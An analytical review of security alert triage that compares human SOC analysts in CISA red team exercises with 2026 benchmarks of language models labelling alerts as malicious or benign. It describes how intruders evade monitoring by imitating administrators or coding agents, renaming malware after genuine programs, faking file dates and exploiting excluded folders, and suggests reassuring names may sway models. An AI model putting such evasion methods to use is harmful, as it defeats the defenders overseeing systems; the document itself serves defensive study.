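A likelihood ratio can change even if intruders do nothing new, because it also depends on how often harmless activity produces the same evidence. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run software on a developer's computer, are now changing how often that happens. They open command windows, read stored passwords, download packages and create network tunnels as part of legitimate work.

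Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reports figures from Intezer, a vendor of automated alert triage. Of roughly 16.9 million alerts, about 73,000, or 0.43%, came from the use of AI tools or otherwise involved AI. The monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% from February to June 2026. Intezer classed 94.1% of them as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks and 0.02% as real attacks.

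That last figure is only about 15 alerts, and the real attacks Fishbein describes were phishing messages that used the names of AI companies, not compromises by an organisation's own agent. If the base rate is 0.02% and missing an attack is 500 times as harmful as escalating a harmless alert, a reviewer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 before escalating, so closing most of these alerts is the correct policy.

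In one case, a code editor's built-in agent started PowerShell, which ran rundll32 with the Windows library comsvcs.dll to copy the memory of a running program. Volt Typhoon used the same library to steal credentials, but the agent was probably trying to fix a software fault. Suppose this behaviour occurs in 30% of intrusions and, before agents, occurred in 0.1% of harmless weeks on a given computer. If agents raise the harmless rate to 1% and intruders behave as before, the likelihood ratio falls from 300 to 30. If an intruder is active in 1 week out of 10,000, the probability that the behaviour comes from an intruder falls from about 3% to 0.3%.

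Reviewers who rely on the old ratio of malicious to harmless alerts will escalate too often. But if they learn to dismiss any activity that a coding agent appears to have started, intruders will be able to disguise their own activity as an agent's. Intezer's system automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts and escalated 5.4% to a person. The company classified the alerts itself, and Fishbein does not report an independent check of the closed ones.

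Also, many of the alerts in the 5.8% were neither attacks nor harmless, because they concerned agents that developers had allowed to act without asking permission. Closing such an alert as routine leaves the exposure in place. Fishbein recommends running agents in an isolated environment, which limits what they can reach and makes their actions easier to distinguish from the user's.

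## Human analysts: field exercises and workplace studies of true alerts that were closed

A SOC rarely learns how many of the alerts it closed were real attacks. Red team exercises partly solve this problem because the testers record their actions, and the defenders can later compare that record with their alerts.

An attack can go unanswered for four quite different reasons:

- No rule matched the activity, or someone had switched the rule off, so there was no alert.
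- There was an alert, but nobody read it.
- An analyst read the alert and judged the activity harmless.
- An analyst suspected an attack but had no authority to act, or did not know whom to tell.

Only an analyst who reads an alert and judges it harmless can have accepted a cover story.

### Five organisations that CISA tested

Four CISA advisories describe tests of five organisations. CISA (2023) covers a 2022 test of a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. A 2024 CISA advisory covers a federal agency that the testers attacked without notice in 2023. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from November 2024, covers another infrastructure operator.

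*A Tale of Two SOCs* (August 2026) is the most useful advisory for comparing analysts. CISA tested two organisations at the same time with similar methods. It identifies them only as Organisation A, in the government sector, and Organisation B, a water utility, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

| Organisation | Advisory | How the defenders did |
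|---|---|---|
| Multi-site operator | 2023 | No reported reaction to 10 of 13 events meant to provoke one |
| Federal agency | 2024 | Had not found the testers after five months, when CISA told the SOC |
| Infrastructure operator | November 2024 | Found much of the activity on Linux after a warning from CISA, and little on Windows |
| Organisation A | 2026 | Never detected the testers |
| Organisation B | 2026 | Isolated the first three computers within 20 minutes |

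The testers eventually controlled the Windows network in all five. In Organisation B they did so only because staff who knew about the exercise let them back in after the SOC had cut them off.

### Alerts that nobody read

At Organisation A, the testers found a web application that still had its default passwords, used it to send phishing messages from an internal address, and got into four workstations. From there they reached three sensitive business systems and the organisation's cloud services.

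The red team also read the SOC's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that they saw the SOC receive low- and medium-severity alerts about their activity and not respond. Thousands of false positives, some of higher severity, had "obscured the alerts triggered by red team activity". CISA's wording suggests that analysts never reviewed most of these alerts, although someone may have glanced at a few and moved on.

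Organisation B received alerts of similar severity and acted on them. Three employees ran the testers' files, and each file set off a medium-severity alert about a program loading an unexpected library, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). The analysts isolated the computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, examined them and reinstalled them. If the program that loaded the library was a trusted one, these analysts saw through a disguise, helped by a rule that flagged the mismatch between program and library.

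The two organisations differed in too many ways to show how much false alarms, or any other single problem, affected the results. Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) reports that Organisation A also had several SOCs with different EDR products, and that their staff could not see each other's alerts. Researchers also disagree about whether false alarms impair SOC work in general. A 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues argued that false positives had no significant effect on the work of the SOCs it covered.

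Some alerts went unread. The federal agency's security software caught and quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the first phishing program, but the SOC's daily routine did not always include checking those alerts. At the infrastructure operator, the software also stopped a phishing program and raised an alert, which CISA says the defenders "neither read nor responded to". These alerts were still valuable after the software had blocked the files, because they were early signs that someone was trying to get in.

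### Activity that raised no alert, or raised one too late

Near the end of two of the tests, the testers stopped hiding and deliberately did things that defenders should notice, including several that administrators also do.

| Test event | Multi-site operator | Infrastructure operator |
|---|---|---|
| New local administrator account on a workstation or server | No reported reaction | Software removed the administrator rights, but nobody detected the change |
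| New account in the domain administrators' group | No reported reaction | The alert for this existed, but was switched off |
| Administrator's account runs programs on other computers | No reported reaction | No reaction identified |
| Bulk collection of data about accounts and computers | Defenders stopped it and isolated the computer | Defenders blocked one of the testers' domains |
| Well-known malicious file on a domain controller | Antivirus removed it | Security software removed it |

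Security software removed the malicious file both times, and people reacted to the bulk collection. Nobody is known to have reacted to the new administrators or to the programs that an administrator's account started on other machines. This fits the idea that intruders benefit from looking like administrators, but it does not show that analysts accepted the disguise.

At the infrastructure operator, nobody reacted to the new domain administrator because the alert was off, so no analyst's judgement was involved. After the testers and their contacts discovered this, staff switched the alert on, the testers repeated the event, and the alert appeared on the dashboard. The 2022 record lists the defenders' reported reaction as "None" but does not make clear whether an alert had appeared. The entry would have been the same if an analyst had seen the new administrator account and assumed that a colleague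 had created it. CISA expected defenders to check such a change with the system's owner, and has no record that anyone did.

CISA's summary of the 2022 test is slightly too harsh. It states that the operator did not detect the testers at all, even when they tried to provoke a response. But the detailed list includes the computer that defenders isolated, the file that antivirus removed, and a simulated ransomware attack that four employees reported.

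Some of the federal agency's servers ran Solaris, a version of the Unix operating system. On these, the testers named a malicious program splunkd, after a genuine log-collection program, and put it one folder away from the real one. The disguise worked because the servers' command log recorded only a program's name by default, so the entries for the two programs were identical. An analyst would have needed another record to find the malicious one.

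The monitoring rules on the agency's Windows computers ignored every program in the Google updater's folder. Any user could read these rules, so the testers could look up where to put their files. The agency's tools also failed to flag one of the testers' programs when a bug made it send 8 GB of data in one afternoon.

Skilled analysts made less difference in the cloud. According to Expert Insights, neither Organisation A nor Organisation B had rules restricting how applications' own identities could sign in. The testers used trusted applications to read staff email at both. At Organisation B, they reactivated a disabled account that owned an application with access to everyone's mailbox, then added a new secret to the application. Organisation B had alerts for unusual cloud activity, and staff blocked one account after a suspicious sign-in. But its alerts for unusual data requests came after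 the testers had gained access, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026).

The testers also relied on valid credentials to reach the Windows network at Organisation B. They found a service account's password in a configuration file and used that account's rights over a domain controller. The defenders did not stop them, and it is unclear whether any of these steps raised an alert. The SOC therefore did much better against new programs on workstations than against the misuse of existing accounts and applications.

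### Suspicions that led nowhere

Paganini writes that Organisation A's analysts had no written procedures for escalating an alert, did not fully understand the systems they watched, and tended to wait when they were unsure. They also had little authority to act. These are good reasons to expect that some suspicions went no further, but the public accounts do not identify any alert that an analyst wanted to pursue and could not.

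At the federal agency, system administrators noticed odd network behaviour and spent weeks investigating it. They searched for files, recorded network traffic, and scanned the server that the testers' program was contacting. The testers watched them do this, then reinstalled the program in a different place with a different server. The administrators had seen through at least part of the disguise, but the SOC, which was responsible for responding to attacks, did not know about their investigation. The agency's later incident report did not mention it either.

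The agency's SOC also could not update detection rules quickly, because other teams controlled the tools. At the infrastructure operator, security staff had warned managers about outdated software on a web server, and the managers had accepted the risk. That warning concerned a weakness rather than an alert, but these staff also could not remove a danger they had recognised.

### Alerts that analysts read and judged harmless

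Across all five tests, CISA documents only one alert that analysts clearly considered and then dismissed. It came from Organisation A and concerned a server running System Center Configuration Manager (SCCM), Microsoft's tool for installing software and changing settings on many Windows computers. The analysts discussed the alert in their chat, could not find out who owned the server or what it was for, and closed the alert as a false positive.

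Strange but legitimate activity is especially likely on an SCCM server, because administrators use it to run programs on other people's computers. Going by the base rate alone, an analyst might reasonably expect an alert from one to be harmless. But an intruder who controls the server can also run programs on those computers, so dismissing a real intrusion would be unusually harmful, and analysts should have a low threshold for escalating. CISA recommends protecting these servers as carefully as domain controllers.

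The analysts closed the alert and recorded that nothing was wrong, but their failure to find the owner did not justify that conclusion. Like a missing change ticket, a failed search can raise the probability of an attack, though only slightly where owners are generally hard to find, as they seem to have been at Organisation A.

It is unclear what the testers did on the server or whether they had disguised it, so the analysts may not have been accepting a cover story. They may simply have expected unfamiliar management servers to cause odd alerts, which would help even an intruder who had done nothing to imitate an administrator.

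The best-known older example has the same ambiguity. In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target, whose malware-detection system had raised alerts during the attack. Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. If that is accurate, somebody read the alerts and made the wrong decision, although people often describe the alerts as ignored. But deciding that activity is not urgent is different from deciding that it is harmless, and the alerts concerned malware, not activity that resembled administration.

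The federal agency's forensic analysts did accept false evidence at a later stage, when they already knew there had been an intrusion. The testers had changed the dates on files and scheduled tasks, and the analysts trusted those dates and got the timeline of the intrusion wrong. The false dates did not affect the decision to investigate.

Expecting an intruder seems to help. The infrastructure operator's staff had left the phishing alert unread, but after CISA told them about the flaw the testers had used to get in, they started hunting and removed the testers from all but four computers over several weeks. They noticed, for example, that someone was using a powerful administrative key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions. Knowing about the break-in gave them good reason to think odd activity was more likely to be hostile. It also gave them a reason to spend time searching, so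 a lower threshold for suspicion cannot fully explain the change. On Windows, where they had little monitoring for account misuse, they still missed most of the testers' activity.

### Twelve analysts and six alerts from their own SOC

CISA's exercises test whole organisations. To measure how often individual analysts misjudge alerts, researchers have to give several people the same alerts and compare their answers with the correct ones. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, searched 257 documents for studies that had asked SOC staff both to judge alerts and to explain their judgements, and found one, which had four participants.

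In April 2025 the researchers ran their own test with 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases taken from that SOC's real alerts, using their normal SIEM and a database of the organisation's machines. They had to label each case a true or false alarm and write down why. The researchers did not tell them how many were true alarms.

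| Case | Researchers' label | Right | Wrong | Blank | Sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | False alarm | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contact with a malware control server | True alarm | 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
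| Malicious PowerShell script | True alarm | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 answers, or 83%. Excluding blank answers, they called 4 of 23 true alarms false and 5 of 46 false alarms true. In signal detection theory, these rates correspond to a *d′* of about 2.2 and a criterion of about 0.15, so as a group the analysts separated the two kinds of alert fairly well and had little bias towards closing alerts.

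That conclusion depends on a single label. The Windows connectivity check is harmless traffic that Windows computers send to find out whether they are online. The researchers list the case as a false alarm, but according to a footnote in the same paper, the machine should never have sent this traffic and the case is a true alarm. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts who called it a false alarm were wrong.

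| | Connectivity check counted as a false alarm | Connectivity check counted as a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms judged false | 4 of 23 (17%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| False alarms judged true | 5 of 46 (11%) | 2 of 34 (6%) |
| *d′* | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Criterion | 0.15 | 0.6 |

With that one change, the share of true alarms that the analysts dismissed more than doubles, and they lean clearly towards closing alerts. The case would also be the study's closest example of a successful disguise, because most of the analysts would have accepted familiar Windows traffic from a machine that had no reason to send it. However, a "true alarm" here might only mean a misconfigured device that someone ought to fix, since the paper does not say that an intruder was involved.

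The two undisputed true alarms also have problems. Security software had already blocked the activity in both, and one of the weakest participants explained an answer by writing "action was prevented, it is OK". That analyst may have understood "false alarm" to mean that there was nothing left to do. In the PowerShell case, another analyst attributed the script to a penetration test, which the researchers quote as an example of detailed reasoning. If the attribution was correct, the alert was a benign trigger rather than an attack.

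Neither case looked much like administration. The alert about the control server suggested a botnet, and the security software had labelled the PowerShell script as a virus. The study is weak evidence of how often analysts would close an alert like the one for the 02:10 task. Its sample is also very small. Even if the 23 answers about true alarms were independent, the real share of true alarms that such analysts would recognise could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 93%.

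### Right verdicts with poor reasons

Just under a third of all answers gave both a correct verdict and a sound explanation. For the developers' traffic, 11 analysts correctly called the alert false, but only one could properly explain why. Some admitted that the traffic just felt normal. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition and experience, or could not put their reasoning into words.

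Such intuition is much less useful against an intruder who has tried to make the activity feel normal. Still, participants who explained a judgement poorly may have judged well. They had about five minutes per case, and people often recognise a familiar pattern faster than they can describe it.

The vulnerability scan was the easiest case. The analysts could settle it by looking up the source address in the database of machines, which showed that it belonged to the organisation's own scanner. All 12 gave the right verdict, and eight explained it correctly. Organisation A's analysts had no comparable answer when they wanted to know what the SCCM server was for.

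Several participants complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. The three who did best compared several log fields, checked them against the database and looked for related events. Self-confidence and years of experience were poor predictors of who would explain the alerts well. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good explanations.

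### Human error rates and comparisons with models

No published human error rate for disguised administrative activity is reliable enough to compare with a model's. The two larger studies of SOC alerts did not measure an error rate. Alahmadi and colleagues relied on interviews, and analysts cannot report an attack if they closed its alert without recognising it. Yang and colleagues sorted alerts by cause, but did not measure how often analysts had judged them correctly.

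CISA's figures cannot fill the gap either. They cover one organisation, which had no reported reaction to 10 of 13 events. That result reflects its rules, software, procedures and staff together, and some of those events may never have reached an analyst.

*SIR-Bench*, a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, states that human analysts detect 85 to 90% of attacks, but attributes this only to unspecified operational data. A reader cannot tell whether a model that scores 80% or 95% on the same test is worse or better than a person, because the paper does not specify which analysts or kinds of attack the figure covers, or how anyone found the attacks that the analysts missed.

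The 17% miss rate from Moosmann and colleagues was measured with a clear method, but it comes from two attacks that software had already blocked, and it rises to 37% if one label changes. A fair comparison would give people and models the same alerts, records and information about how common attacks are. A SOC could collect the human data by adding alerts from past red team exercises to its analysts' ordinary queue. To estimate a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points, it would need roughly 220 independent judgements of real attacks, nearly ten times as many as the study collected.

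## Tests on labelled alerts: do language models lean towards calling activity harmless?

A language model can judge thousands of alerts that analysts have already labelled, so its error rates are easier to measure than a person's. Several teams published such tests in 2026. In one, some models called most of the attacks harmless, while in others, some models flagged most of the harmless activity.

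### Windows detections that analysts had already judged

Khanna and colleagues ran the largest test, and the one closest to the 02:10 alert. Five models each had to label 1,000 Windows detections as malicious or benign. Analysts at a large SOC had already labelled these detections. Three of the models were Claude models from Anthropic and two were open-weight Nemotron models from Nvidia, and none had special training for the task.

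In the table, benign recall is the share of harmless alerts that the model labelled benign, and malicious recall is the share of attacks that it labelled malicious. The last two columns apply the earlier formulas to the paper's recall figures and are not in the paper itself. A higher *d′* means the model separates attacks from harmless alerts better, and a criterion *c* above zero means it leans towards closing alerts.

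| Model | Benign recall | Malicious recall | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 47.0% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 50.9% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.3% | 31.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 80.6% | 50.3% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 63.7% | 67.2% | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Khanna and colleagues describe the Claude results as a "systematic bias" towards benign. All three Claude models lean that way, but Nemotron-3-Super does too, about as much as Sonnet.

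The results also depended on how well each model could tell attacks from harmless activity, as well as on its bias. Opus did this much better than any other model, but it missed more than half of the attacks because it called so few alerts malicious. Nano caught two-thirds of the attacks but also flagged 36% of the harmless alerts. Overall accuracy was almost the same for the two models, at 66.6% for Opus and 65.8% for Nano. Haiku and Nano were about equally good at telling attacks from harmless activity, and differed almost entirely in their threshold for calling an alert malicious.

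### Whether Opus set its threshold in the wrong place

The paper does not state how many of the 1,000 detections were attacks, but its figures imply the answer. Accuracy is an average of the two recalls, weighted by how common each kind of alert is. If *m* is the share of attacks, the figures for Opus give:

0.470 × *m* + 0.972 × (1 − *m*) = 0.666

so *m* is about 0.61. The results for Sonnet and Haiku give the same share. Opus therefore missed about 323 of 610 attacks and raised about 11 false alarms on 390 harmless alerts. For that mix, its threshold was much too high.

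Few SOCs have such a queue. Kaspersky's analysts, for example, dismissed about 87% of the alerts they handled. Khanna and colleagues print two versions of their instructions to the models but don't specify which one the Claude models received. Neither version includes how common attacks are. If a model treated the alerts as an ordinary queue, it would have had some reason to lean towards calling them benign.

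Under the formula for the best criterion, Opus's threshold would be right if harmless alerts outnumbered attacks by about six to one and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. If a missed attack were as bad as 500 needless investigations, the threshold would be right only if about 1 alert in 3,100 was an attack.

In the earlier example, with 2 attacks per 1,000 alerts and the same cost ratio of 500, Opus's errors would cost as much as about 560 investigations per 1,000 alerts. Nano's would cost as much as about 690, even though Nano misses fewer attacks. With a neutral threshold, the figure for Opus would fall to about 360. A SOC in that position would do better to adjust Opus to flag more alerts than to replace it with Nano.

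Opus's threshold can therefore fairly be called biased in this sample, and probably in any SOC where missed attacks do great harm. But the results do not show that Opus accepted cover stories, because the paper does not sort the missed attacks by technique. They may have been programs disguised as Windows components, or detections with too little information to judge.

The records may also have encouraged benign verdicts. Each could include the share of a rule's past detections that were real threats, which is close to a base rate for that rule.

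### Training a model on the analysts' verdicts

The team also trained Nano for the task on 388,336 detections from eight weeks. They used the next two weeks for validation (choosing between versions and setting cut-offs) and the following week for the final test.

1. A program rewrote the instructions many times and kept the versions that worked best. This raised accuracy on the validation data from 62.0% to 72.0%.
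2. The model wrote out its reasoning for each detection, and the team trained it on the reasoning that ended in the analysts' label. When the model got a detection wrong, an untrained copy received the right answer and wrote an explanation as if it had worked the answer out alone. Accuracy rose to 81.7%.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward only if its label was right and its answer had the correct format. Accuracy rose to 87.7%, but was 82.6% in the test week.

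The first step had also produced instructions that reached 87.5% without training the model. The team rejected them because they relied on fixed cut-offs, such as calling a detection benign if its prevalence was 70 or more. A few numbers in the record evidently predict most of the analysts' verdicts, but the prevalence rule would close almost any alert about an intruder who used a common Windows tool.

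Changing only its threshold might also bring Opus close to the trained model. If its judgements follow the bell curves that signal detection theory assumes, the best threshold for this sample would give it an accuracy of about 83%. This estimate is rough because it reconstructs a whole curve from one pair of error rates.

### Alerts marked safe to close

The system closes an alert automatically only if a second model, the calibrator, gives the benign label high confidence. The team had the first model label each training detection four times, marked each label correct or incorrect, and trained the calibrator to predict those marks. An untrained calibrator was useless because its confidence was nearly the same for every alert.

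Analysts told the team they would accept automatic closing if 98% of the closed alerts were harmless, and the team set the cut-off to reach that figure on the validation data. In the test week the figure fell to 90.8%, so the share of attacks among the alerts marked safe to close had risen from 2% to about 9% within a few weeks. Khanna and colleagues attribute the fall to the first model's lower accuracy on the newer detections, and recommend regular recalibration.

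The one-in-eleven figure depends on how common attacks were. If 61% of all detections in the test week were attacks, as in the sample of 1,000, the system would have closed about 1,100 of roughly 26,000 attacks, or 4%. In a queue with few attacks, the same error rates would leave far fewer attacks among the closed alerts. Even so, a cut-off chosen on past alerts does not guarantee the same safety a few weeks later.

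The fall also weakens the paper's main comparison, which is between the reasoning system and a copy of Nano that the team trained to give a label without reasoning. At the strictest setting, the reasoning system closed 64.8% of harmless alerts and the simpler model closed 21.8%. But the simpler model was much safer, because 98.3% of the alerts it closed were harmless, compared with 90.8% for the reasoning system. At its next setting, the simpler model closed 75.6% of harmless alerts with a precision of 89.2%, close to the reasoning system's. The reasoning system had a clearer advantage in identifying attacks. At about 99% precision, it identified 53.0% of them, compared with 34.7% for the simpler model.

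### What training on mostly harmless activity could explain

A model that learns from examples also learns how common each label is. If nearly all of its examples are harmless, it can score well by calling almost everything harmless.

Shoeb and colleagues blame this effect for the failures of several smaller classifiers that read Windows commands. Their data had about 15 harmless commands for every malicious one. A classifier based on BERT, an early language model, got 99.29% of the validation commands right. The team also tested it on 50 malicious commands from reports on Volt Typhoon and 50 harmless commands that used the same Windows tools. It recognised only 58% of the malicious ones, and a simpler classifier based on word counts recognised 50%.

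Their overall accuracy implies that both classifiers still labelled 90% of the harmless commands correctly, so they leaned towards harmless, as the explanation predicts. But their training data included none of the Volt Typhoon commands, so unfamiliarity may also have lowered their accuracy. When the team added altered versions of commands to BERT's training data, its accuracy on the 100 commands rose from 74% to 84%.

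The team's own system, SENTINEL, correctly identified 94% of the malicious commands and 90% of the harmless ones. To offset the imbalance between the two classes, its training weighted each malicious command about 15 times as heavily as a harmless one. SENTINEL also processed commands character by character and analysed several together, so the result does not show how much the weighting contributed.

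Imbalanced training can explain why a model's threshold for calling activity malicious is too high, but this explanation is less convincing for general-purpose models such as Claude, which learned from very broad collections of text. Those collections may well describe ordinary computing more often than attacks, which could make a model expect harmless activity. But other models with similarly broad training lean strongly towards calling activity malicious.

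### Models that flagged most harmless activity

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditBench, a test built from Windows and Linux logs that record individual actions, such as a program opening a file. In the triage part, five models read the logs in chunks and rated how suspicious the activity was. The table combines the results for the test's two data sources.

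| Model | Attack scenarios caught | Harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 15 of 166 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10 | 12 of 166 (7%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 24 of 166 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 133 of 166 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 134 of 166 (81%) |

The two columns are scored differently. A model was credited with catching an attack if it flagged any chunk of the scenario, but each harmless chunk it flagged counted as a separate error. A typical attack scenario had five or six chunks, so a model that flagged 80% of chunks at random would have caught nearly every attack. The Gemini models' perfect score in the first column is therefore very weak evidence of skill. GPT-5's score is better evidence, because a model that flagged 9% of chunks at random would have caught only about 40% of the attacks.

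The format of the logs had a large effect on how often the Gemini models flagged harmless activity. The figures in the table are for a compact format, in which each line gives a program, an action and the thing it acted on. Anand and colleagues also tested five of the harmless scenarios with the original Linux logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 18 of 21 chunks in the compact format but only 2 of 32 in the original one. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 18 of 21 in the compact format and 7 of 32 in the original. The activity was the same in both formats, so a model's readiness to suspect an attack depends partly on how the logs are presented.

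Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms from across all parts of the test, each raised by at least four of the five models. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. One scheduled task, "clear_logs", ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat". Gemini 2.5 Pro described the task's name as "the most damning evidence". In another case, models treated a script called "invis.vbs" as suspicious.

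If an alarming name makes a model more likely to flag an activity, a reassuring one may make it less likely to. That would help an intruder who names a task after an updater, but AuditBench did not test for this effect, and none of its attacks tried to deceive a model. Four of the 19 false alarms were understandable, because they involved activity that a careful analyst might want to investigate, such as turning off a system integrity check.

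### Eight models and 178 laboratory alerts

Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, generated alerts in a small laboratory network. Of the 178 they selected, 104 came from simulated attacks and 74 from harmless activity. Eight models labelled each alert as a true or false positive without seeing related events. The results for four OpenAI models show how far the threshold can vary. As before, *d′* and *c* are calculated from the published error rates.

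| Model | Attacks recognised | Harmless alerts flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 70% | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 73% | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 30% | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 93% | 34% | 1.9 | −0.5 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o separated attacks from harmless alerts almost equally well. GPT-4.1 missed 30% of the attacks and GPT-4o only 6%, because GPT-4o labelled alerts as attacks much more readily. GPT-4.5 Preview was better than both at telling attacks from harmless alerts.

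The instructions may have added to the false alarms, because they asked for "true positive" or "false positive" without defining either. In one of the harmless scenarios, an administrator downloaded EICAR, a harmless file that security products detect by design so that people can test them. Microsoft would call an alert about that download a benign true positive, but "true positive" would have counted as a wrong answer in this test.

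Several of the simulated attacks used PowerShell and other built-in Windows tools, but few of the harmless scenarios involved administrators using the same tools. The network also had telltale names, such as "soclab.internal", which Rieger and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the models. A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording and other details of these alerts, balanced precision and recall better than any of the language models. The malicious and harmless alerts probably differed in ways that a reviewer could spot without understanding anyone's intent.

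### Models that could look for evidence

Two other tests gave models tools to examine the evidence, and both found high detection rates. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 794 cases in Amazon's cloud, based on 129 patterns from real incident records. The agent ran on an unnamed frontier model and could search the cloud's activity logs and look up accounts and permissions. It recognised 97.1% of the 475 attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the 319 harmless cases. These rates give a *d′* of about 2.5 and a criterion of −0.6, so the agent leaned towards escalation.

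The harmless cases are unusually relevant to disguised intrusions because they include legitimate administration that resembles an attack, automated software deployments, and access by a partner organisation. In each case, an investigator could find clear evidence that the activity was innocent, but such evidence may not exist on a real network. The attacks were also not designed to look like administration, so the 97.1% does not measure how well the agent would detect a disguise.

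The agent did worst on harmless cases about suspected malicious files, dismissing only 47.8% of them. The cloud logs did not record what happened inside a virtual machine, so the agent often could not see what a file had done. It still recognised 96.3% of the attacks in that category. It seems to have escalated when evidence was missing, whereas the analysts at CISA's Organisation A closed an alert after failing to find a server's owner. The overall figure of 73.4% for harmless cases may be a little too high, since the published results by category combine to give about 69%.

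In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave four models a series of alerts, each with a recording of the network traffic behind it, which the models could examine with standard tools. This part of their test, SIABench, used 135 alerts from two public collections of traffic.

| Model | Attacks recognised | Harmless alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 |
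| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 68 of 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 of 55 | 46 of 80 |

On SIABench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one attack and wrongly flagged seven harmless alerts, so it leaned slightly towards suspicion. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, missed about half of the attacks in Khanna and colleagues' test. The difference in the alerts is a likelier explanation than the later model having become much more trusting. Many of the SIABench attacks were noisy, such as password guessing and floods of traffic, and the model could examine the traffic itself. Khanna and colleagues used Windows detection records, which are short summaries of events that may have innocent explanations.

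### When a model may answer "uncertain"

Most of these tests allowed only two labels. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) also allowed "uncertain" and let the model ask for one more round of evidence. The only information in the alert was "Suspicious behaviour" on a web server. Four models chose searches to run on the server's logs, summarised the results and gave a verdict. Each did this 100 times with logs from an attack and 100 times with logs from a quiet period.

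| Model | Attack called malicious | Attack called benign | Harmless called benign | Harmless called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-5-mini never missed the attack, but it also never cleared the harmless case. Whether that makes it too suspicious depends on how a SOC handles "uncertain" answers. If the SOC sends those alerts to analysts, they would still have to decide every harmless alert themselves, but if it closes them, the model would raise no false alarms.

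The models answered quite differently without the log searches. Given only the alert and a short statistical overview, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time, and Gemma answered "benign" every time, even during the attack. According to the paper's text, all four models called the attack benign at this stage, but in its results table three of them mostly answered "uncertain".

Each percentage comes from 100 repetitions of one case, so it measures how consistent a model is, not how well it would do on 100 different alerts. The attack included 286 failed sign-ins to one account, which look little like careful administration.

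Khanna and colleagues' results might also have been different if Opus could have answered "uncertain". It may have labelled some attacks benign only because it had to choose.

### Which tests include administrators' tools

| Test | Material | Share of attacks | Administration with tools that intruders also use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Real Windows detections | About 61% | Probably common, but no separate results |
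| Shoeb and colleagues | Windows commands | 50% | Same tools in attacks and harmless commands |
| Anand and colleagues | Windows and Linux logs | 10 of 25 scenarios | Some, in the harmless scenarios |
| Rieger and colleagues | Laboratory alerts | 58% | Mostly on the attack side |
| Begimher and colleagues | Cloud incidents | 60% | Harmless cases that resemble attacks |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Network traffic | 41% | None evident |
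| Eilertsen and colleagues | Web-server logs | 50% | None evident |

Attacks are far more common in all of these tests than in most SOC queues. This strongly affects accuracy and the share of closed alerts that are attacks. It probably does not explain why untrained models leaned in different directions, because they generally judged each case separately and could not learn how common attacks were. The type of evidence, the instructions, the permitted answers and real differences between models are more likely causes.

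Only Shoeb and colleagues deliberately matched malicious and harmless uses of the same Windows tools, and they tested small specialised classifiers on 100 commands. Khanna and colleagues could probably learn more from their existing data by reporting results separately for detections involving PowerShell, remote-management software and scheduled tasks. If Opus missed many more attacks in that group than among ordinary malware, that would be much better evidence that it accepts the disguise.

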